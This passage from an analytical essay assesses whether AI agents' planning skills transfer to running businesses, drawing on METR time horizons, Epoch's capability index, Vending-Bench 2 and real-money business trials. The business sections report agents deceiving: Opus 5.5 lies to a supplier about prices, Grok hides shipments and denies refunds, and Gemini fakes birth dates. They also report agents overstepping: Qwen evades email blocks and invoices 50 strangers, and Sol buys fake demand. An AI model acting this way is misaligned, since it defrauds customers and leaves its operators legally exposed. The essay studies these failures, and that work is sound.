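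Kim and colleagues found two similar ways to make training more stable. One was to let the agent combine several actions into one, such as filling three Sudoku cells in a turn. The other was to divide the task into subgoals and reward the agent for reaching each one. Both work by shortening the task, though, and someone has to know where to divide it. A program can check whether a three-by-three block in Sudoku is complete, but a company's founder has no such check, and choosing the subgoals is a large part of strategy.

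Agents trained on these shortened tasks could often manage longer ones. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that a model trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells could still solve some with 45, but that the agents struggled when a puzzle needed a technique they had not seen in training. This fits the idea that practice on short tasks makes each step more reliable, since the agents could take more steps of a familiar kind but had not become better at working out new kinds.

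*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) found that training on short workflows prepared a model poorly for longer ones. A model with 1.7 billion parameters learned to imitate correct four-stage workflows, then completed every four-stage task, 25% of eight-stage tasks and no sixteen-stage tasks. In separate tests of each stage, the model received a correct version of everything before it. Beyond the fourth stage, it chose the right action 68.8% of the time in eight-stage tasks and 50.4% of the time in sixteen-stage tasks. At 68.8% per stage, the chance of completing the four additional stages is 22%, close to the observed 25%. At 50.4%, the chance of completing twelve additional stages is almost zero. The model had perfected the stages it had practised but was guessing at many of the later ones. It could learn longer workflows when trained on them directly.

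Increasing task length gradually during training may work better. *h1* (2025) joined school mathematics problems into chains and trained a model on short chains first, then on longer ones. This improved the model's results on chains and on harder single problems, including some from the AIME mathematics competition. The paper found that training improved both the chance of solving one problem and the ability to use earlier results correctly further down a chain, so greater accuracy at each step explains only part of the gain.

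However, training on more distant goals isn't always better. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), agents that learned by imitation got worse at reaching nearby goals as their training goals became more distant. The decline was milder with RL. The researchers concluded that distance alone couldn't explain the decline.

*R-Horizon*, which tests models on linked reasoning problems, touches on prioritisation as well as execution. It found that even the most advanced models of the time did much worse on linked problems than on single ones, and had trouble dividing their thinking sensibly between them. This is a small version of a manager's difficulty, since effort spent on the first problem leaves less for the rest.

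### Learning to plan from scratch

Companies keep their training data secret, so Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, trained a model from scratch and controlled all the data it learned from. They invented three worlds, based on alchemy, livestock and electronics, each with thousands of items and made-up recipes for combining them. In each task, the agent received the ingredients it needed, along with some it didn't, and had to make a particular item. Short tasks took one to five steps, medium tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more. There were 480 test tasks of each length. The figures below count a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded.

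After training only on short tasks, the model solved 93.1% of short tasks, 0.8% of medium tasks and no long ones. It had learned the individual recipes but could not chain them together. The researchers then added 5% of the available medium-length examples to the training data, keeping the number of training steps the same. The number of medium tasks solved rose from 4 to 249, or 51.9%. Evidently the model needed only some examples of longer plans to combine recipes it had already learned.

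Adding 5% of the examples helped much less with long tasks than with medium ones. With all the short and medium examples but no long ones, the model solved 2.7% of long tasks. Adding 5% of the long examples raised this to 11.5%, and adding half of them raised it to 78.5%. Training on tasks of one length hardly helped with the next length up, since the 5% of medium examples that worked so well for medium tasks left success on long tasks at 1.3%.

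These figures may also be noisy. When the researchers added the first 5% of long examples, the average success rate on medium tasks fell from 87.7% to 41.6%, but with half of the long examples it was back at 88.1%. There is no obvious reason why a few long examples should do such harm and many should do none, so part of the difference may be chance variation between training runs. The drop in success from short to medium tasks is far too large and consistent to be chance, as it appeared in all three worlds.

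Models also did better when they wrote out how each action would change the situation before taking it. Compared with simply choosing an action, this raised the average success rate by 9.4 points on short tasks and 45.8 points on long ones. Poor examples did the most harm to long plans. When the researchers mixed four styles of good solution with eight styles of inferior one, the model kept some ability on short tasks but almost none on long ones. If this holds more widely, models may struggle to learn strategy from the records of real projects, which are full of wasted effort and mistakes.

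Men and colleagues also found that later training with RL helped only within a certain range. It was unnecessary where the model already planned well. Where the model's earlier training was too poor or the task too long, the model had too little ability for RL to improve. Planning ability transferred to unseen environments if the same general way of planning suited both the old and new environments, but training in an environment that called for a conflicting way of planning could make a model forget what it had learned.

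### Learning an environment over several tasks

In most RL, the agent starts every task afresh, whereas people who run a business get better at it as they come to know their customers and suppliers. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) directly trained an agent to learn from experience in this way, using sequences of related tasks in one environment. After each task, the agent writes a note on what it learned, and the software adds the note to the agent's instructions for the next task. The agent earns credit for its results on later tasks as well as the current one, so training rewards it for writing notes that help later, even though writing a note doesn't itself solve a task.

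The simplest test is a version of the game FrozenLake, in which the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes. Four buttons, A to D, move it up, down, left and right, but the agent isn't told which button does what, and the assignment changes with each new environment. An agent that starts beside three holes will fall into one on its first move 75% of the time, regardless of its ability. It can only do well by working out what each button does and passing that information on.

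Chen and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on sequences of four such tasks. Its success rate rose from 18% to 45% on the first task and from 28% to 76% on the fourth. Experience of the three earlier tasks therefore raised its success rate by about 10 percentage points before training and about 31 after. The improvement extended to larger maps and to sequences of eight tasks.

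The trained agent also did better in two unfamiliar environments, a game of discovering recipes and a simulated computer terminal. In the terminal, however, it did no better on later tasks in a sequence than on earlier ones, so the gain can't have come from its notes. The researchers suspect that the tasks in each sequence were too unrelated for notes to help.

They then trained a model with 27 billion parameters in three simulated worlds, which covered physics equations, control systems and finding cheap routes across a grid. In the grid world, each square has a hidden cost, and the agent discovers the costs near its path. It has to choose between a route it knows to be fairly cheap and an unexplored one that might save money on every later trip. The untrained model handled this question of priorities badly. It did better on its first trip than on later ones because the partial map and its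 own notes confused it.

After training, the model earned higher rewards on later tasks and nearly matched Qwen3.8-Max, a stronger model from a newer generation. However, it had practised in these three worlds, and the researchers ran Qwen3.8-Max at a low reasoning setting. The result is evidence that practice can teach an agent to put effort into gathering information that will help it later. The experiment didn't test whether the agent would also do this outside grid worlds, such as in a sales department.

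### From small models to large ones

Most of the models in these experiments had between 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies sell, so the results may not hold for larger ones. A large model begins with more knowledge and more ways of solving problems, so training has more to build on. Surge's 122-billion-parameter model, trained on office work, also improved at fixing software, a task further from its training than most of those Xi and colleagues tested. Xi and colleagues found almost the same average gains in new environments at 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, but this is weak evidence about large models because both of those sizes are small.

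Size alone doesn't guarantee transfer, since DeepSeek's much larger model improved at general tool use only when its RL tasks were varied. Liu and colleagues' results also call for caution because they trained each agent with RL in a single environment, while Amodei's argument is about training across a great many. Both sides would expect poor transfer from one environment. The failure to combine short plans into longer ones is a more serious difficulty for the general view, but Men and colleagues' model was not trained on any books or web pages, whereas a commercial model is trained on descriptions of countless long projects before RL begins. No theory yet explains how findings from the first kind of model apply to the second. *The Horizon Gap* concludes that nobody can predict how performance will decline as tasks get longer, and lists as an open question whether reliability over long tasks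 improves with scale at all.

The simplicity of the environments is a harder limitation to overcome than the size of the models. Sokoban penalises careless early moves and the grid with hidden costs rewards exploration, so both require planning. But in all these environments, the designers chose the goal, wrote fixed rules and decided what counted as success. In WebShop, for example, the agent looks for a product that a customer has described and does not have to decide what the shop should sell.

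## How one model's scores compare across domains

Outsiders can't run controlled experiments on the strongest commercial models, but they can compare how well one model does at different kinds of work. If the general view is right, models that are strong in software should be strong in most other fields too, whereas if the narrow view is right, they should be much weaker wherever companies have trained them less. Most of these comparisons use either the time horizon, which compares models with people, or the Epoch Capabilities Index, which compares models with one another.

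### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks under roughly the same conditions as the agent, as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, an average that gives less weight to very slow ones. The agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

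chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's software tasks β averaged about 0.6, so each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with a two-hour horizon would have a 65% chance of success on a one-hour task, 35% on a four-hour task, and 80% on a task of about 24 minutes.

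The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It is also only an average. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, when the model's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Many of the results therefore depend on something other than length, even within software.

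### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the same idea to nine existing benchmarks, mostly using published scores instead of running new tests. Where a benchmark had only an overall score, METR assumed a β of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score, so the individual figures are rough.

| Kind of work | 50% horizon of the best models at the time | Time for the horizon to double |
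|---|---|---|
| Software, competitive programming, mathematics contests and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes, sometimes more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's Full Self-Driving) | Not comparable, because METR used a different method | About 20 months |

METR's own software tasks were in the middle of the leading group. Their horizon was about 100 minutes and doubled roughly every four months. On a set of mathematics contest problems, the horizon doubled in about three months.

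A model that could do programming tasks that take a person over an hour and a half would fail half the time on computer-use tasks that take a minute or two. This gap seems to favour the narrow view, but poor planning may not have caused it. OSWorld's developers had traced 75% of failures on their test, one of the two for computer use, to inaccurate mouse clicks, which are errors of execution. METR doubted that this could explain equally poor results on WebArena, where agents could read the structure of a web page instead of looking at a picture of it.

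Tesla's slow progress on driving shows only that AI improves at different speeds in different domains. It has little bearing on transfer, because Tesla's system is not a language model that was trained to code and then tested on driving. METR also pointed out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks hardly test.

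### Where the horizons stand now

Those levels are long out of date. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours by March 2026. METR updated its measurements on November 20. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

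Progress outside software has been just as striking. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The model also scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. This is the agent's own working time, so it doesn't translate into a time horizon, but agents that finish most such tasks have clearly overcome the trouble with mouse clicks.

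The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also added more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

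Designing a useful test is much closer to prioritisation than fixing a bug is, because the designer has to decide what is worth measuring. So models with very long horizons on checkable tasks still did badly at this kind of judgement. However, this evidence comes from only two tasks, and METR's staff may have strict standards that many human proposals would presumably fail to meet too.

### Why an eight-hour horizon doesn't automate a working day

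METR's time estimates assume a person who is new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelance contractor. An experienced employee who already knows the code and the customers would finish sooner, so a task that METR rates at eight hours may take them only part of a day. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

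A 50% chance of success is also too low for many purposes. In a note for METR in January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors wrote that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the fitted curve with a β of 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have a 98% horizon of about five minutes. This figure is only illustrative, because the curve is unreliable at its extremes. The author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very varied tasks of each length.

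None of the tasks in the suite at that time involved a conversation with a person, so the author couldn't say whether an AI with a three-year horizon would be able to complete a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager. This difference matters to anyone who wants an AI system to take over a whole job, because a manager who gives regular feedback may be doing much of the prioritising.

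The steps in METR's long tasks depend on one another. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals new problems and the agent has to remember what it has tried. The agent often has to change course, but it knows from the start that the goal is a working system.

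### How few tasks support the upper range

The longest horizons are based on very little data. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, notes that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that took people one to two hours, but its horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of the six that took two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. Most of those six were cybersecurity contests, and the essay suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training its model to hack.

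The essay also argues more generally that the horizon could grow quickly without much improvement elsewhere, because the topics of METR's tasks are public and closely match what AI companies train for anyway. METR employees replied that other curves produce the same exponential trend, but a co-author of the original paper agreed that the limited number and range of tasks were among its main weaknesses.

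METR has since enlarged its collection twice. *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, raised the total from 170 tasks to 228 and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 on the new collection, although the model hadn't changed. Cotra reported a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are again estimates.

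The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow.

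However, successive doublings of a time horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the systems than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If the time people need is such an uneven guide to difficulty within software, comparing horizons between software and other work must be even less precise.

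### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI avoids human times altogether. Its index combines many benchmarks into one score, using a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch estimates all three from the scores alone. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150, it should score 59% and 72%. The capability scale is arbitrary, because Epoch set it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

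Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes versions of the index for single domains. These keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index, then re-estimate a model's capability from its results in one domain. A model with a general score of 155 and a mathematics score of 160 does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160.

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had a general score of 166 on this scale and a record 170 in mathematics. In software it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167 in software and 164 in general. When a model solves about half of a benchmark, a three-point lead on this scale corresponds to about 6 more percentage points if the benchmark has WeirdML's slope, and about 15 if it has ARC-AGI's.

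A gap of that size in one comparison could be noise. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for leading models in 2026 extend roughly three points either way, even for the general score, which draws on more benchmarks. But the pattern has lasted for years. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better at software and worse at mathematics than their general scores would predict. The mathematics gap had shrunk to a point or less in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

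Models that are strong in software are generally strong in mathematics too, with modest differences between their scores in the two domains. GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software scores are six points apart, while its general score is 16 points above that of GPT-5, released in August 2025. But both domains have plenty of results that can be checked, so companies can train models heavily on each.

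The index would also miss a weakness that all models share. Its scale depends on how models compare with one another, so if every model were hopeless at strategy, the best of them would still get a high strategy score. Nor can the domain scores reveal whether mathematics is improving faster than software, because Epoch's method makes every domain rise at the pace of the general index. Coverage is a further limit. When Epoch built a cybersecurity version, it had to bring in 34 extra benchmarks, because the general index contained almost none. And a high general score doesn't guarantee competence at a job. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the index, yet neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on its own staff's tasks, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

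### How much one common factor explains

A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks rank models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so how models rank at coding is a good guide to how they rank at mathematics.

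Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted combinations of scores that account for as much of the variation as possible. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. It gave every benchmark a positive weight, and the largest weights were all similar, so it amounts to a general score. Most of the remaining components accounted for no more variation than components of random data do.

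The second component was borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks, such as work in a simulated company, but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic made the five highest-scoring models and OpenAI made the five lowest, so Epoch called the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and had not invested similarly in advanced mathematics, where its models were not exceptional. Epoch took this as slight evidence of limits on transfer between domains.

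Other analyses disagree about the number of factors. *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found a single factor. It attributes such disagreements to the choice of tests and models. Epoch had to fill in missing scores using scores from similar models, which may have made its benchmarks look more alike than they are. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), who analysed more than 4,000 models in *AI Cartography*, warn that combined leaderboard scores contain substantial measurement noise.

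### Why correlation doesn't prove transfer

A large common factor could arise in two ways, which Epoch calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds, and benchmark scores would look much the same in both. In the deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a company that improves it makes its model better at everything. In the contingent world, every ability needs separate work, but companies pay for all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

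Scores in two domains can correlate perfectly even if training in one does nothing for the other. Suppose a company releases four models in a row that score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on coding and 10, 30, 50 and 70 on negotiation. The company may have bought new exercises for both domains before each release, and the coding exercises may not have improved negotiation at all. Greater size and computing power could also have raised both scores. Epoch similarly warns that a wide range of release dates strengthens its own correlations, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

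The similar growth rates that METR found in software and computer use could have the same two explanations. METR's and Epoch's measures both showed progress speeding up in 2024, but that agreement doesn't settle which explanation is right either. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* suggests that the speed-up may be an artefact common to both measures, because the choice of benchmarks is not independent of the models.

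If coding scores were unrelated to results in other fields, it would be hard to argue that coding practice builds a powerful general ability. The high correlations rule out that objection to the general view, but they don't refute the narrow view, because a company could produce them by training its model in many fields at once. Surge's office-work experiment is much smaller, but it is better evidence of transfer than any of these correlations because its researchers knew what they had added to the training.

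Whether we are in the contingent world or the deep world matters more for strategy than for most skills. In the contingent world, Epoch expects models to keep improving in all areas as long as companies can afford the data and computing power for each new skill. Strategy would probably lag, because companies can't easily train it directly. In the deep world, strategy would improve along with everything else.

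Epoch suggests testing this by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that models can't have seen follow the general factor. But outsiders can only guess which tasks are unusual for a model. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make models look narrower than they are.

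## Running a shop: Vending-Bench 2 and real businesses

Unlike Epoch's index, business tests can reveal a weakness in strategy that all models share, because they measure how much money an agent makes or loses. In a test by the research group Andon Labs, an agent manages a simulated vending machine for a year, and the best agents now make a steady profit. But when Andon Labs gave three leading models real money to start 15 businesses, every business lost money.

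### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent's score is its bank balance after one simulated year, and unsold stock doesn't count. The agent searches the web for wholesalers, orders by email, moves deliveries from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. An agent that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days, and its run would end before the year was over.

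Andon Labs used what it had learned from real vending machines to make Vending-Bench 2 messier than the first version. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try a bait-and-switch, and even the honest ones bargain for as much as they can get. Deliveries may arrive late, trusted suppliers may go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand costly refunds at any time. The agent has tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

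Sales in the simulation follow a formula, which *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes for the first version. The language model GPT-4o gave each product a base level of sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, charging 10% more than the reference price would cut sales by about 20%. The simulation then adjusted sales for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of goods on offer, and added random noise. The agent never saw these numbers but could learn about them by changing prices and watching what sold.

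The agent has to decide how much cash to spend on stock, how long to haggle, and whether to keep a second supplier in reserve. Because the software reliably carries out commands such as setting a price, many of the agent's mistakes are errors of judgement. A rule-based baseline would make the scores easier to interpret. If a short program that reordered the best-selling drinks from the cheapest supplier did as well as the leading models, the models' profits would be little evidence of strategic skill.

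### From breakdowns to steady profits

The first version, from February 2025, tested whether agents could stay coherent. Backlund and Petersson, who founded Andon Labs, made every part of the job simple so that only the length of the run would be difficult. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished its five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, but it sold nothing in at least one of them. The only person who tried the task worked on it for five hours and finished with $844.

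Every model had runs that broke down. In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent wrongly believed that its orders had arrived, so it could not stock the machine. It decided to close the business, and when the $2 fees kept leaving its account, it tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these breakdowns and when the model's context filled up, so a lack of memory doesn't seem to have caused them. The agent's strategy of ordering and selling drinks was sound, but it lost track of its situation and then made things worse by acting on a false belief.

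Agents now run the machine far better. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached an average balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, which cost $104 in computing fees for the simulated year, compared with $810 for Astra. BusinessDay gives much lower figures for earlier leaders, with $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. The record has risen roughly linearly, by about $822 a month.

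Epoch AI cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the year, or about $171 a day. Astra made $41 a day. If the best model's result keeps rising by $822 a month, it will take almost five more years to reach $63,000, though progress may not stay linear. Because the estimate assumes good play, it doesn't establish that a typical shopkeeper would beat Astra.

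The rising scores are also weaker evidence for transfer than they may seem. The test has been public since early 2025, so AI companies may have trained their models on similar shop simulations, and the improvement could come from that practice.

### What the better agents do differently

The most successful models on Vending-Bench 2 tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year and buy their stock at good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers, according to Andon Labs. Weaker agents used to fail to keep up steady tool use. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3-mini had long spells in which it only waited for the next day. An agent that stays active all year can still buy badly, which is closer to a failure of strategy.

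Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a recent example, came 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings. The model placed only small orders, so it couldn't get wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. It also recognised the test and remembered from the original paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a set-up. Recalling how the simulation worked evidently didn't help it run the shop well, and its suspicion may have made it too cautious.

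The best coding models don't necessarily make the most money. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Fable 5.1 led an index of coding agents but earned about a third as much as Astra in the vending simulation.

| Model | Coding Agent Index | Vending-Bench 2 balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | $5,422 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | $15,515 |
| Claude Opus 5 | About 67 | $11,182 |
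| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 65 | $9,619 |

These four models are nearly equal at coding but very unequal at running the vending machine, so something other than coding skill must explain most of the difference. This is a problem for the idea that practice on code builds a general ability to pursue goals. But all four are excellent coders, and models of this generation both code much better and earn far more than those of early 2025. Good general skills may be necessary for running the machine but not sufficient.

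Some agents also improved their terms by deceiving the simulated suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote the message, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier had refused its request for $1.00. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it would hide duplicate shipments, and it refused to refund most customers. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, avoided refunds and coordinated prices with rivals.

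It isn't clear how much money these tricks made, but they can't be essential, because Astra never lied and still earned the most. A bluff that works in the simulation might fail in real life. In the first version, GPT-4o wrote the suppliers' replies, and skill at negotiating with language models may not carry over to people. The paper on CEO-Bench, a simulated software company, criticises this use of language models as suppliers.

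### Fifteen real businesses

In a trial that began on November 30, 2026, Andon Labs had agents come up with their own businesses and run them with real money. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists the results of 15 businesses, five each for Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Each business started with $1,000 and ran for 77 hours.

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), each business had a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agent running it could start other agents to help. The agents could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers. They had to offer easy refunds, deliver within 24 hours and sell something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

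| Model | Losses of its five businesses | Sales | Revenue | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | 1 | $128 | $256 |

These losses leave out the cost of running the models, so the true losses were larger.

Astra came first because it spent so little. According to Faisal, it spent only $65 per business on adverts, asked people for help 21 times and would not agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses. It also interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Andon Labs said Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Andon Labs thought this conclusion came more from pessimism than from data.

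Fable was the only agent that sold steadily. It earned $316 from four energy-code reports, which builders need for permits, and $338 from two short-notice orders of funeral programmes. If each business's spending equalled its revenue plus its loss, the funeral business spent about $841 and earned 40 cents for each dollar spent, while the permit business earned about 70 cents. Half of Fable's total loss came from the funeral business.

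All 12 sales in the trial came through Google Ads. Faisal reports that 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's adverts bought something, compared with about 4% for typical businesses run by people. At that rate, Fable's 11 sales came from roughly 650 clicks. A 4% rate would have produced about 26 sales and, at the same average price, about $1,640. Fable's businesses spent roughly $1,700, so they would have come close to breaking even if the extra orders cost little to fulfil. Andon Labs likewise concluded that leading models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close.

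Neon was the most independent of the three and completed tasks that the others passed to a person. But it twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it didn't have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date. A ranking by profit can't show this difference, which would matter to anyone legally responsible for the business.

### How much 77 hours can show

The scoring rewarded inaction. An agent that never spent any of its $1,000 would have beaten all 15 businesses, whereas in the vending simulation the daily fee would have bankrupted it. Astra's first place is therefore poor evidence of good strategy, although its caution suited the contest. The agents had little reason to run adverts, because they had so little time left to profit from what they learned. Over a year, spending $200 to find out which of five ideas people will pay for could be an excellent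 investment.

The short trial was also unfair to the agents. It left out most of what long-term strategy involves, such as bringing customers back, improving a product after complaints and dropping one line of business for another. The rules excluded products that a chatbot could make on request, which are among the easiest for an agent to produce. The trial also took place just before Christmas, which is an unusual time for selling.

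The average losses of Astra and Fable differ by $113, about 1.3 standard errors with only five businesses each, so another trial could easily reverse their ranking.

These agents did not make a profit, but the trial does not show whether a competent founder would have, because no people took part for comparison. A person who had to invent a business, build a website and find customers in 77 hours might well lose money too. The 4% conversion rate is a general figure for human-run businesses, most of which have had more than three days to improve their websites.

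### Two trials by Bottleneck Labs

Bottleneck Labs ran a smaller set of real trials with much looser rules. In the first, *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent spent 24 hours trying to expand an iPhone app with 61 users. The agent had $350, its own computer and no limit on tokens.

The agent started by checking the app's cash, revenue, users and subscriptions. It correctly identified several parts of the code that could be better, but decided its time was better spent finding customers. That was a sensible priority because hardly anyone used the app, though improving the code would have been an easier choice for a model with strong coding skills.

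Acting on it was much harder. Bot detectors kept the agent off sites such as Reddit, and it couldn't log in properly to buy adverts from Apple or Meta. It then paid $99.50 for 50 testers and encouraged them to buy the app to make its numbers look better. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times and ended by making the app free. The app gained five users and no revenue. This was partly due to the researchers' set-up, because the bank's system for issuing cards was broken. But the set-up didn't force the agent to buy fake demand or to keep changing the price before it could learn whether the last change had worked.

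In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs reports giving seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. The models earned no revenue from customers. They sent 2,797 emails, but the adverts they bought appeared only 76 times and their sites had 11 genuine visitors. Most slept for more than half of the 72 hours, one for more than 40 hours without a break.

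Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 built a service that audits public code repositories, then emailed their owners until its email providers blocked it. Next it used the payment company Stripe, because Stripe emails invoices to customers itself, and billed 50 strangers a total of $12,350 for work none of them had ordered. Grok 4.5 offered to rewrite people's CVs and emailed hundreds of job seekers, one of whom complained publicly about getting three messages a day. The researchers stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

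Qwen was good at getting around obstacles, a skill that coding practice also rewards. It found a way to deliver its messages but did not address the bigger problem, which was that nobody had asked for the service. Andon Labs' ban on unsolicited messages may have helped its own agents by pushing them toward adverts, which reach people who are already looking for something.

These trials are weaker evidence than Make Me a Million-Bench because each model had only one run, and the researchers cut two of the runs short. But they do suggest that strict rules weren't the only reason for the lack of sales in Andon Labs' trial, since agents with far more freedom sold nothing.

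### What the simulation supplies

Vending-Bench 2 settles several questions that the founder of a real business has to answer.

| | Vending-Bench 2 | Make Me a Million-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| What to sell | Snacks and drinks, with a choice of products | Anything that the rules allow |
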